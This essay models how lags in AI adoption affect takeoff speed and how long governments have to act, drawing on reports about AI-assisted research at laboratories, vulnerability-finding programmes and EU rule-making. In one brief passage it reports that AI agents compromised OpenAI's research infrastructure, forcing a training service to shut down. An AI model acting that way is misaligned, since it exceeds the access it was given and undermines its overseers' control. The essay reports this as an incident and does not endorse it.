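The slow growth in hours of AI use suggests that many firms will benefit from AI years after it could first help them. That would delay AI's effect on the economy, but it would not necessarily slow takeoff, which depends on how fast the effects build up once they begin. A delay of fixed length would make the build-up start later without slowing it.

### A fixed delay

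Suppose the ability of the best AI, F, doubles every T years, and everyone outside the laboratories uses whatever was best L years ago. The ability in use, D, is then

D(t) = F(t − L)

and the best AI is ahead of it by a factor of

F/D = 2^(L/T).

This factor stays the same over time, because D also doubles every T years. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or 0.3 years. A two-year lag covers 2/0.3 ≈ 6.7 doublings, so the best AI's time horizon is about 100 times that of the AI in use.

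| Lag | Gap if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Gap if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 4 times |
| 5 years | 100,000 times | 32 times |

The gap is very sensitive to the doubling time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. At that rate, a two-year lag gives a 64-fold gap. In either case, a hospital two years behind would see its AI improve as fast as the laboratories' AI had improved two years earlier.

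The adoption lag affects takeoff speed only if its length changes. F grows at a rate of ln(2)/0.3 ≈ 2.31 a year. If the lag lengthens by half a year every year, the ability of the AI in use grows at only half that rate. If a two-year lag shrinks to nothing over two years, users get four years of progress in two, so AI improves twice as fast for them as it does in the laboratories. People who expect AI to remove the barriers to its own adoption are predicting a shrinking lag, and therefore a more sudden change than laboratory progress would suggest.

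### A spread of delays

In practice some firms update quickly and others hardly ever. A second model allows for this by assuming that users as a group close the gap at a rate λ. If U is the average ability in use,

dU/dt = λ(F − U).

To find where this settles, suppose U is a constant fraction c of F. The left side is then cgF and the right side is λ(1 − c)F, so

c = λ/(λ + g).

With λ = 0.5 and g = 2.31, average use settles at a fraction c, about 18%, of what the best AI can do, and then grows at the same rate as the best AI.

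The same equation describes firms that switch to the best AI at random moments, once every two years on average. The average firm's AI is still two years old, as in the first model, but the best AI is only 5.6 times ahead of average use rather than 100 times. The gap is smaller because recently updated firms raise the average. At any moment, about 14% of firms have updated within the past 3.6 months, and they have 57% of all the ability in use. The median firm is about 25 times behind the best AI. Total gains in such an economy could be large while most firms noticed little change.

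If the laboratories' progress became twice as fast, average use would also grow twice as fast, even though it would fall from 18% to about 10% of the best AI. The gap between the laboratories and everyone else can therefore widen while change speeds up for everyone.

These numbers only illustrate how lags work, because an agent that can finish a 100-hour task is not worth 100 times as much as one that can finish a one-hour task. Suppose instead that each doubling of task length adds 1% to a country's output once firms are using the more capable agents. A two-year lag would then leave output about 7% lower than with no lag, but AI would add about 3.3% a year either way. Nobody knows what a doubling is worth, and it may be worth much less in a care home than in a software firm.

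### When growth itself slows

The economist Charles Jones and his co-authors argue that "weak links" could hold growth down even if AI keeps improving. If output needs many different tasks, and more of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, the tasks that stay slow limit total output.

If AI does 30% of the work in an economy, people do the rest at their usual pace, and the AI doubles in speed every year, Amdahl's law implies that the economy as a whole will never work more than about 1.43 times as fast as it did at the start.

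| Year | Speed of AI's part of the work | Output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.18 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.29 | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.36 | 5% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.39 | 3% |

Output cannot pass 1.43, however fast the AI becomes, unless AI takes over more of the work. At 65% of the work, the ceiling doubles to 2.86. Adoption lags matter a great deal because firms raise the ceiling by giving AI new kinds of work, which means changing jobs and routines. Using a better model for the same work only moves them closer to the old ceiling.

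This argument gives no fixed limit either, since a general enough AI could eventually take on the slow tasks too. So far, AI is weakest on tasks where nobody can check the result automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

Growth could also slow because the laboratories need money. If customers' payments were the only source of funds for better AI, each year's progress would depend on what customers were already using, and a delay in use would slow down everything after it. In the simplest version,

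dF/dt = a·F(t − L),

and the growth rate g must satisfy g = a·e^(−gL). Take a = 2.31. With no lag, ability doubles every 3.6 months as before. With a two-year lag, g falls to 0.64 a year and ability doubles only every 13 months. The same lag that cost no growth in the first model makes progress more than three times slower in this one.

Investors can prevent this by paying in advance, and so far they have. Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, put AI capital spending at $650 billion a year, about 2% of American GDP. Late in the year, Anthropic's annualized sales were about a tenth of that spending. The third model would become more realistic if investors lost patience before customers arrived. Amodei's caution in ordering computing power is an example of this at one company.

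### AI that does AI research

Reluctance to adopt AI outside the AI laboratories would not slow one route to a fast takeoff. If AI speeds up AI research, the laboratories can use it to improve their next model, then use that model to improve the one after it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The tasks changed over those months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

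Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex jobs involving inference code, the software that runs finished models. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher has to do the whole task if the agent fails. If the agent's success rate is p, the researcher spends 0.5 + 3(1 − p) hours per task on average.

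| Agent's success rate | Researcher's time per task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (March, tasks of two to four hours) | 2.8 hours | 6% |
| 46% (October, the same) | 2.1 hours | 29% |
| 25% (inference code) | 2.75 hours | 8% |
| 79% (checks on training runs) | 1.1 hours | 62% |

Doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% makes the saving nearly five times as large. Agents are barely worth using while they fail most of the time, but they change the job once they are right most of the time. Adoption could therefore look slow for a long time and then speed up sharply, even if the agents improve steadily.

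According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. On a logistic curve, going from 1% to 26% in half a year implies a growth rate of r ≈ 7 a year, and a rise from 10% to 90% would take about seven months. The comparable figure for AI's share of American work hours was 17 years at best. The two figures measure different things, and Claude supplied some of the ratings behind Anthropic's, but rating errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

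METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined whether AI assistance had sped up progress at the company. METR's staff, who had unusual access to Anthropic, found that its models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (range 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Outsiders cannot check the most important step, attributing the speed-up to AI.

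### How much faster must the researchers be?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if progress has doubled, the researchers' own work must have sped up by much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Cotra reasons that models improve partly through more computing power for training and partly through better methods. Growth in computing power has not sped up. If it supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress, better methods would have to arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

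Finding better methods takes researchers' work and also computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

speed of discovery = √(research work × experiments).

If the experiments stay the same, making discovery 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much research work. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she puts today's figure at about 10 times, but stresses that this is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12 times. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because staff often overestimate how much AI helps them.

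The square root in this formula matters a lot because it means research work can always partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If it could not, and experiments took a fixed half of the time, ten times as much research work would make discovery only 1.8 times faster, and no amount would make it more than twice as fast. Kwa, a METR researcher, makes a similar point about faster coding, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

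Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the assessment counts against the strongest bottleneck views among economists. These views predict that more research work will make little difference while computing power grows at its old rate, yet progress has roughly doubled. He thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, which he had always found more plausible. He considers it much more likely than before that AI will soon do all AI research, but only somewhat more likely that progress will then keep accelerating by itself. Even without that acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

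His caution seems right. The lower end of Cotra's range, a doubling in the speed of discovery, is about what the strict bottleneck would allow. A further large speed-up without a matching rise in computing power would be much better evidence against weak links in research.

### Do laboratories face organisational lags too?

AI laboratories should be the easiest organisations to reorganise around AI because their staff know the technology, nobody has to approve a purchase, and the managers want the change. But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that a few OpenAI researchers ran many agents while most used them sparingly and hesitantly. Surveys find the same split between keen and reluctant users among American workers, and at OpenAI neither price nor access to experts could explain it.

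The split seems to have narrowed quickly. By October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI, and agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher each day. At customer prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day. Kahn reports that some teams had stopped holding office hours because agents now did the troubleshooting. If the two accounts are comparable, the lag is months for a laboratory, compared with years for a medical practice.

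Keener staff could not remove every delay. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The latest models meant for release went two weeks without reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns by trial and reward. As agents do more of the research, security failures like this one may do more damage, and a laboratory that responds to them properly will lose time.

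The need to check results is another limit on takeoff speed. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports. Many experiments in AI research have no proof-checker to catch mistakes, so a laboratory that produces ten times as many candidate improvements may need many more people or computers to test them.

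People were also still choosing most of the research directions. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the company's November study complained about agents' judgement and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said agents had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so choosing directions may not be a weak link for long.

Laboratories can therefore do this research without waiting for customers, but whatever they build with it would still face the usual lags elsewhere.

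### "Recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption"

In February 2026, Citrini Research and Alap Shah published an imaginary memo from June 2028. In it, AI had replaced so many office workers that American unemployment stood at 10.2% and the S&P 500 had fallen by 38% (Fortune, 2026). Citadel Securities replied that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption." It argued that the memo confused AI that improves itself with an economy that adopts AI ever faster.

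Citadel's argument mostly matches the view that organisations set the pace of AI adoption, and it expects adoption to level off along the usual S-curve. It also found that the share of American adults using AI for work every day was unexpectedly stable. If job losses were imminent, that share should have risen sharply.

Citadel adds that computing power also limits adoption, and no adviser could remove that limit. Replacing office workers would take many times more computing power than AI uses now. If demand for computing grows faster than supply, its price rises until a person is cheaper for some tasks. Suppose an AI processes a batch of insurance claims for $20 and a clerk would cost $30. If the price of computing rises by 60%, the AI costs $32 and the insurer keeps the clerk. More efficient models loosen this limit over time, so it restrains adoption most when demand rises suddenly, as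 it would in a fast takeoff.

The S-curve is the weaker part of the case. The share of firms using a technology has to level off, but the technology itself can keep improving. In both lag models, the ability of the AI in use would still double every few months even if every firm had adopted AI years ago.

*Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a post on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour, offers a more serious reply. It accepts everything Citadel says about slow organisations but questions whether they would survive competition from firms that use AI well. The share of workers who rely on AI might stay small while firms built around it won most of the market.

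How fast new firms replace old ones depends on how fast the new firms grow. Suppose they start with 5% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to their rivals' rises 50% a year. They would reach half the market after about seven years. Their share follows another logistic curve, with r = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.4, which is slightly slower than the rate at which American firms are already adopting AI. If the ratio doubles each year instead, they reach half the market in a little over four years. Replacement speeds up diffusion only where customers can switch easily, as news readers can but few hospital patients can.

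Citadel is right that self-improving AI would not automatically produce a self-accelerating economy. Its argument gives much less reason to think that a takeoff would be gradual once it reached customers, because several years of slow adoption could leave many AI capabilities unused, and new firms could then exploit them.

### Forecasts that allow for deployment

Forecasters assume very different lags between AI capability and adoption. In an expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to put the machines to work, was 2116, implying a lag of 69 years. The wording of such questions can move answers by 10 to 15 years, so wording alone cannot explain the gap. The gap may also reflect experts who had not thought hard about both questions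 together.

Davidson's earlier takeoff model, in the 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, accounts for deployment in its definition of what AI can do. It counts a task as one that AI can "readily" perform only if automating it would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and workflow changes. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from readily performing 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to readily performing all of them.

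A year would have been plenty of time for Bun's conversion but far too short for most American medical practices to learn to use electronic records well. Davidson's three-year estimate therefore covers how long AI takes to become capable, with a modest allowance for putting it to use, and many workplaces would take longer to adopt it.

How long the economic change lasts depends on how the adoption lag differs between the first tasks AI can do and the last. If AI can readily do the first group of tasks in year 0 and the last group in year 3, the change lasts three years plus the last group's lag minus the first group's.

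| Lag for the first tasks | Lag for the last tasks | When the economy feels it | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | Years 2 to 5 | 3 years |
| 1 year | 6 years | Years 1 to 9 | 8 years |
| 4 years | 1 year | All in year 4 | Almost none |

The second row fits the view that organisations set the pace, if the last tasks are the ones that hospitals, courts and regulators guard most closely. The third row could happen if today's firms take years to adopt simple uses of AI but later systems install themselves. In that case, slow adoption now would make the takeoff later and much more abrupt.

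## What adoption lags imply for policy windows

Slow adoption today gives governments some years to prepare, but it does not guarantee a gradual takeoff later. How much they can do depends on when they learn enough to act and when it becomes too late.

### When a window opens and closes

A policy window opens when officials know enough about a use of AI to write a rule that would do more good than harm, and it closes when so many people depend on that use that changing it would be too disruptive.

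Suppose letting agencies start using AI to choose tenants. In the first year, nobody can tell whether it rejects people unfairly. Five years later, the agencies have dismissed the staff who read applications, and landlords' insurers insist on an AI score. A rule that would have been a nuisance in the second year would now force the whole industry to reorganise. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Radical Optionality* applies it to AI, arguing that governments may lock in bad rules if they act early, but may be unable to act at all if they wait.

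The adoption curve gives a rough idea of how long a policy window lasts. If problems become visible once 10% of firms use a technology, and rules become very expensive once 50% do, the window lasts ln(9)/r years, where r is the logistic growth rate. That is about 4.4 years at the rate of 0.5 a year that American surveys imply for AI use of any kind, and 2.2 years at twice that rate. Each use of AI has its own window. The one for drafting emails has probably closed, while the one for settling insurance claims without human review may hardly have opened.

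### Why slow adoption could help

Narayanan and Kapoor think the long path from a new model to its effects on society gives people many chances to intervene. In AI as Normal Technology they argue that both harms and benefits arise when people put AI to use, so employers, courts and regulators can all influence the outcome. They do not expect anyone to predict the harms well. Most observers failed to foresee the trouble AI companions caused, and the AI manipulation of elections that many predicted had not appeared by late 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it.

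*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the early internet as an example. Teenagers could bring down large shopping sites, and self-spreading programs did billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their software automatically and issuing fixes faster, and governments did not restrict computers. The American government did restrict encryption software to keep it from criminals, but the courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

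*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, depending on where it interrupts the harm. Suppose a fraudster uses AI to send a builder a convincing invoice with a false bank account number. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example through prosecutions. Defence makes it less likely to succeed, as when the builder phones the supplier before paying into a new account. Remedy limits the loss, as when the bank can reverse the payment. None of these requires control over who has the AI.

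Bernardi and colleagues think such control will become harder as AI gets cheaper to build. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. A government that tried to restrict a fixed level of ability would have to supervise smaller and smaller organisations, and eventually individuals.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner makes a similar argument about terrorists and hackers in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the best models gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. During the buffer, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could use the time to train power grid operators, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment.

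Unlike an adoption lag, a buffer ends once anyone can get the ability, even if hardly anyone has used it. Suppose a hacking ability becomes widely available nine months after a laboratory first demonstrates it, and a water company that starts replacing its vulnerable control software at the demonstration needs 18 months to finish. The company would be exposed for nine months. Toner suggests lengthening buffers by predicting dangerous abilities earlier and delaying their release. If testers predicted the ability six months before the demonstration and developers delayed its release by three months, the company would have the 18 months it needs.

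Toner describes gaps of months or years between the best private models and openly available equivalents, but warns that this buffer may still be too short if AI advances very fast or several new threats arrive together. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at a few months at most, which leaves defenders less time to prepare and makes preparation more urgent.

### When gradual adoption is best

Even a planner who cared about everyone's welfare might want a useful technology to spread slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models when this is the case. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster, but the new one may turn out to have very harmful uses. If this disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a later one less likely.

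A sector should switch when

gain from switching this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × value lost if stuck.

In the example, the chance that the technology is dangerous starts at 20%. If it is dangerous, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times the sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. With these numbers, the model gives the following shares.

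| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of one | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology improves 2.6% a year | The same, at 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |

After the early years, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. A sector that cannot abandon it also suffers growing losses. This holds only where the damage exceeds the benefit. Otherwise, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

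These dates are not a forecast for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they call for caution about their conclusions. Their result about the order of adoption is more useful. Firms pursue their own profits and ignore much of the damage to others, so they adopt too fast and sometimes in the wrong sectors first. A social media company, for example, may profit from AI that floods a country with false stories. Slow adoption caused by missing skills or old software does not correct the order, because the firms that adopt first are those that find AI easiest or most profitable.

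A tax on all AI use would slow adoption in every sector but leave the order in which sectors adopt AI unchanged. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors adopt freely and high-risk ones must wait until a set date. They note that the EU's AI Act, which puts stricter duties on high-risk uses, has a similar structure.

### What if people learn only by using it?

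The model assumes that society learns about the dangers at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans instead assumes that society discovers harms only through real use, and shows that rapid adoption can then be best.

Suppose an AI tool would bring a region £1 million a year in benefits, but has a 40% chance of also doing £3 million a year of damage. Using it this year loses £200,000 on average. But if full use reveals whether the damage is real, the region can drop a harmful tool next year and keep a harmless one. The 60% chance of keeping a harmless tool is worth about £540,000 if £1 next year counts as 90p today. The region therefore gains £340,000 on average by trying it.

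However, the region must be able to stop using the tool. If it could not, adopting the tool fully would lose £380,000 on average over the two years, and the best choice would be not to use it.

Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can show whether a model helps someone design a pathogen, and learning this from experience would be too dangerous. But they cannot show how tenants will fare when letting agencies rely on AI scores. For harms like these, slow adoption gives people time but little information unless somebody records what goes wrong. Gans's result also suggests that making AI easy to remove is a cheap way to keep a policy window open. A benefits office that keeps a few staff who can assess claims by hand can switch off a faulty system, whereas an office that has dismissed them all may have to keep using it while it looks for replacements.

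### Attackers don't need a training course

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal can clone a manager's voice to request a bank transfer without going through purchasing or a compliance review, for example. Their case for slow economic effects therefore gives no reason to expect slow misuse. Slow adoption may even make misuse worse, because the hospitals and small firms that are slow to adopt AI will also be slow to defend themselves with it.

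Software security gives some idea of how fast defenders can move. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that, in one academic test, language models found under 20% of known flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers its strongest models so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. This is close to what Toner recommends doing with a buffer.

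Anthropic (2026) publishes its results for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November, its models had found many more possible flaws than people could deal with.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers answered | 3,635 |
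| Flaws with a released repair | 629 |

The outside firms judged 94% of the flaws they checked to be real. Anthropic calls this human checking "the rate limiting step". The firms' work covers about a year of findings, so at the same pace they would need about five more years to check the rest. Anthropic has partly avoided the delay by sending 3,225 reports to maintainers without an independent check, which leaves the checking to them.

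*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a less favorable count by the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total grew by 11,813 between early September and November, while the number marked fixed grew by 15.

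The figure of 217 repairs is too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that it counts only those of the 629 that are also marked "fixed" in the ledger. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft repaired in their own software. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a reason to criticise a rival source. But even 629 is only 12% of the flaws reported, and users aren't protected until they install the released repairs.

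Some unrepaired reports leave nobody in danger. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly numbered flaws that it credits to Anthropic. That is mildly reassuring, but VulnCheck's count covers only flaws with a public number and attacks that somebody noticed.

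Careful checking seems to help, though it limits scale. Cornelißen runs a small AI search for flaws that checks each one and includes proof before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. He has a stake in his method, and 120 reports are much easier to handle than 5,000. Still, judging by the ledger, early access to a model provides a useful buffer only if there are enough people to do the repairs. Here too, a shortage of skilled people slows the benefits of AI and leaves the dangers in place for longer.

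### Governments have lags too

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that sorts job applications or marks exams, were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2026 an amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

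The first of these duties will apply six years and eight months after it was proposed. That is longer than the 4.4-year window in the earlier calculation, though drafting began well before most firms used any AI. If European firms adopt at the American rate, the odds of a firm using AI will nearly double during the 16-month delay. In a country where 20% of firms used AI in August 2026, about 33% would use it by December 2027.

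The delay was defensible because the technical standards that tell firms how to comply were late, and without them the EU would have been enforcing rules that few firms knew how to follow. But a slow start to adoption helps governments only if they move faster than the firms they regulate, and the EU fell behind its own timetable despite starting early.

American politics gives no more reason for confidence. Kapoor and Narayanan write that people on both sides of the AI debate support audits, transparency and legal protection for safety researchers, yet their essay could point to no concrete federal action on them. They blame a political system with too many opportunities to block a decision. Resilience also requires more ordinary competence than a ban, because schools, power companies and local governments all have to act, and nobody can order thousands of water companies to become good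 at security the way a president can order restrictions on a few AI companies. This weakens their proposal for resilience, as they half admit.

### Public programmes that speed up adoption

While some officials write rules for AI, others are paying to spread it. Most of these programmes grew out of existing advisory services.

The American Cooperative Extension system, the network of state advisers that began with farming, has built a question-answering service called ExtensionBot and a data platform called MERLIN. Weibe, Patel and colleagues (2026) surveyed the system's leaders and researchers in mid-2025 for the *2026 National AI Report*. Among respondents, 73% described their leadership as enthusiastic or cautiously optimistic about AI, but only 17% reported that different units worked on it together. About half were unsure where their institution's AI policy was heading, and 27% did not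 know how it paid for AI projects. These percentages are rough because only 47 people replied, from 29 states. The report measures readiness and does not show whether farmers or families benefit, but advisers who have no guidance on using AI are poorly placed to advise others on it.

The Manufacturing Extension Partnership has centres in every American state that help small factories improve their methods, and Congress gave it about $175 million in 2024. A 1999 study by the economist Ronald Jarmin found that output per worker grew 3.4 to 16% more at client factories than at others between 1987 and 1992. Factories chose whether to seek help, so more motivated managers may explain part of the gain. Advice on machine tools is also an imperfect guide to advice on AI. The Small Business Development Centers, which advise small firms of all kinds at nearly 1,000 sites, received about $140 million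 in federal money in 2024. A bill introduced in 2025, the AI for Main Street Act, would have them teach those firms about AI.

If both programmes spent their combined $315 million of federal money on AI advisers, at the earlier illustrative price of $50,000 a firm, they could help 6,300 firms a year, or about one in every thousand American employers. That budget is around 3% of what the large AI suppliers announced for their own engineers in 2026. Suppliers will therefore decide which firms get intensive help, unless public programmes grow or find much cheaper methods.

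The EU's Digital Innovation Hubs let small firms and public bodies try out a technology before buying it. The EU set aside €329 million for the hubs through 2023, and national and regional funders add more. The hubs score each client's digital skills before and after helping. A rising score is weak evidence that the hubs helped, because most firms were becoming more digital anyway and the hubs have no comparison group. Singapore's Enterprise Compute Initiative, announced in the 2025 budget with up to S$150 million, pairs firms with large cloud companies that supply AI tools, computing power and consultants. This gets help to firms quickly, but the consultants work for the companies that sell the computing power.

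### Spreading the benefits without losing the time

If these programmes work, they shorten the policy window. Raising the growth rate of adoption from 0.5 to 0.75 a year would cut the time from 10% to 50% of firms from 4.4 years to 2.9. The firms that gained 18 months of benefits would mostly be small ones that would otherwise have waited longest. Delaying the programmes to give regulators more time would therefore hurt the firms with the least help.

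The conflict is less sharp than it appears from these numbers. Public programmes are so small that cutting them would barely delay adoption. They can also choose which uses of AI to speed up. Helping a hospital find and repair flaws in its software closes the gap between attackers and defenders, so there is little reason to delay it. But a programme could wait for evidence before promoting AI that decides which patients the hospital sees first.

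Advisers could also make the policy window more useful. An adviser who visits 100 letting agencies a year could report unfair rejections long before a court saw them, if the programme asked for reports and did not punish advisers whose clients had problems. The programme could also check a random tenth of its clients' AI systems after a year, as BRAC did with the mothers it taught. Regulators need such records to learn from adoption, in Gans's terms, before the window closes.

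### Policies for a window of unknown length

Some policies are worthwhile only if AI spreads slowly enough.

| Policy | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for evidence of harm before making rules | Harm shows up while most firms can still change course | Most firms depend on AI before anyone has measured the harm |
| Allow risky uses one sector at a time | Regulators can keep firms from adopting early | Staff use AI unofficially, or the dates slip |
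| Hold back models with dangerous abilities | Defenders use the months gained | The repairs take longer than the delay |
| Retrain workers for particular jobs | The new jobs last for years | AI learns the new job soon after the workers do |

If AI takes over a job three years after a worker starts a two-year course to qualify for it, the worker gets one year of pay from that job. Unemployment insurance that automatically pays more when joblessness rises doesn't require policymakers to guess which jobs will last, and it costs little if few people lose their jobs.

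Other measures are worth having whether AI spreads over five years or 30. Volunteers who maintain widely used software already have a backlog of repairs and need paid help now. A duty to report serious AI failures would open policy windows earlier, because officials would learn of problems from the first users. Public bodies can keep windows open longer by requiring a way to switch off any AI system they buy and do the work without it. Legislators can agree in advance what a regulator may do in an emergency, and for how long, so that it does not have to wait years for a new law. *Radical Optionality* argues that building this kind of capacity makes sense for optimists and pessimists alike, because the stakes and the uncertainty are high.

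Governments would also know sooner which kind of window they have if they measured how heavily firms rely on AI. A statistics office could ask a few hundred insurers, banks and hospitals each quarter what share of their decisions AI made without human review. If that share rose from 2% to 10% in a year, regulators would know they had far less time to act than the slow growth in the number of firms using AI suggests.
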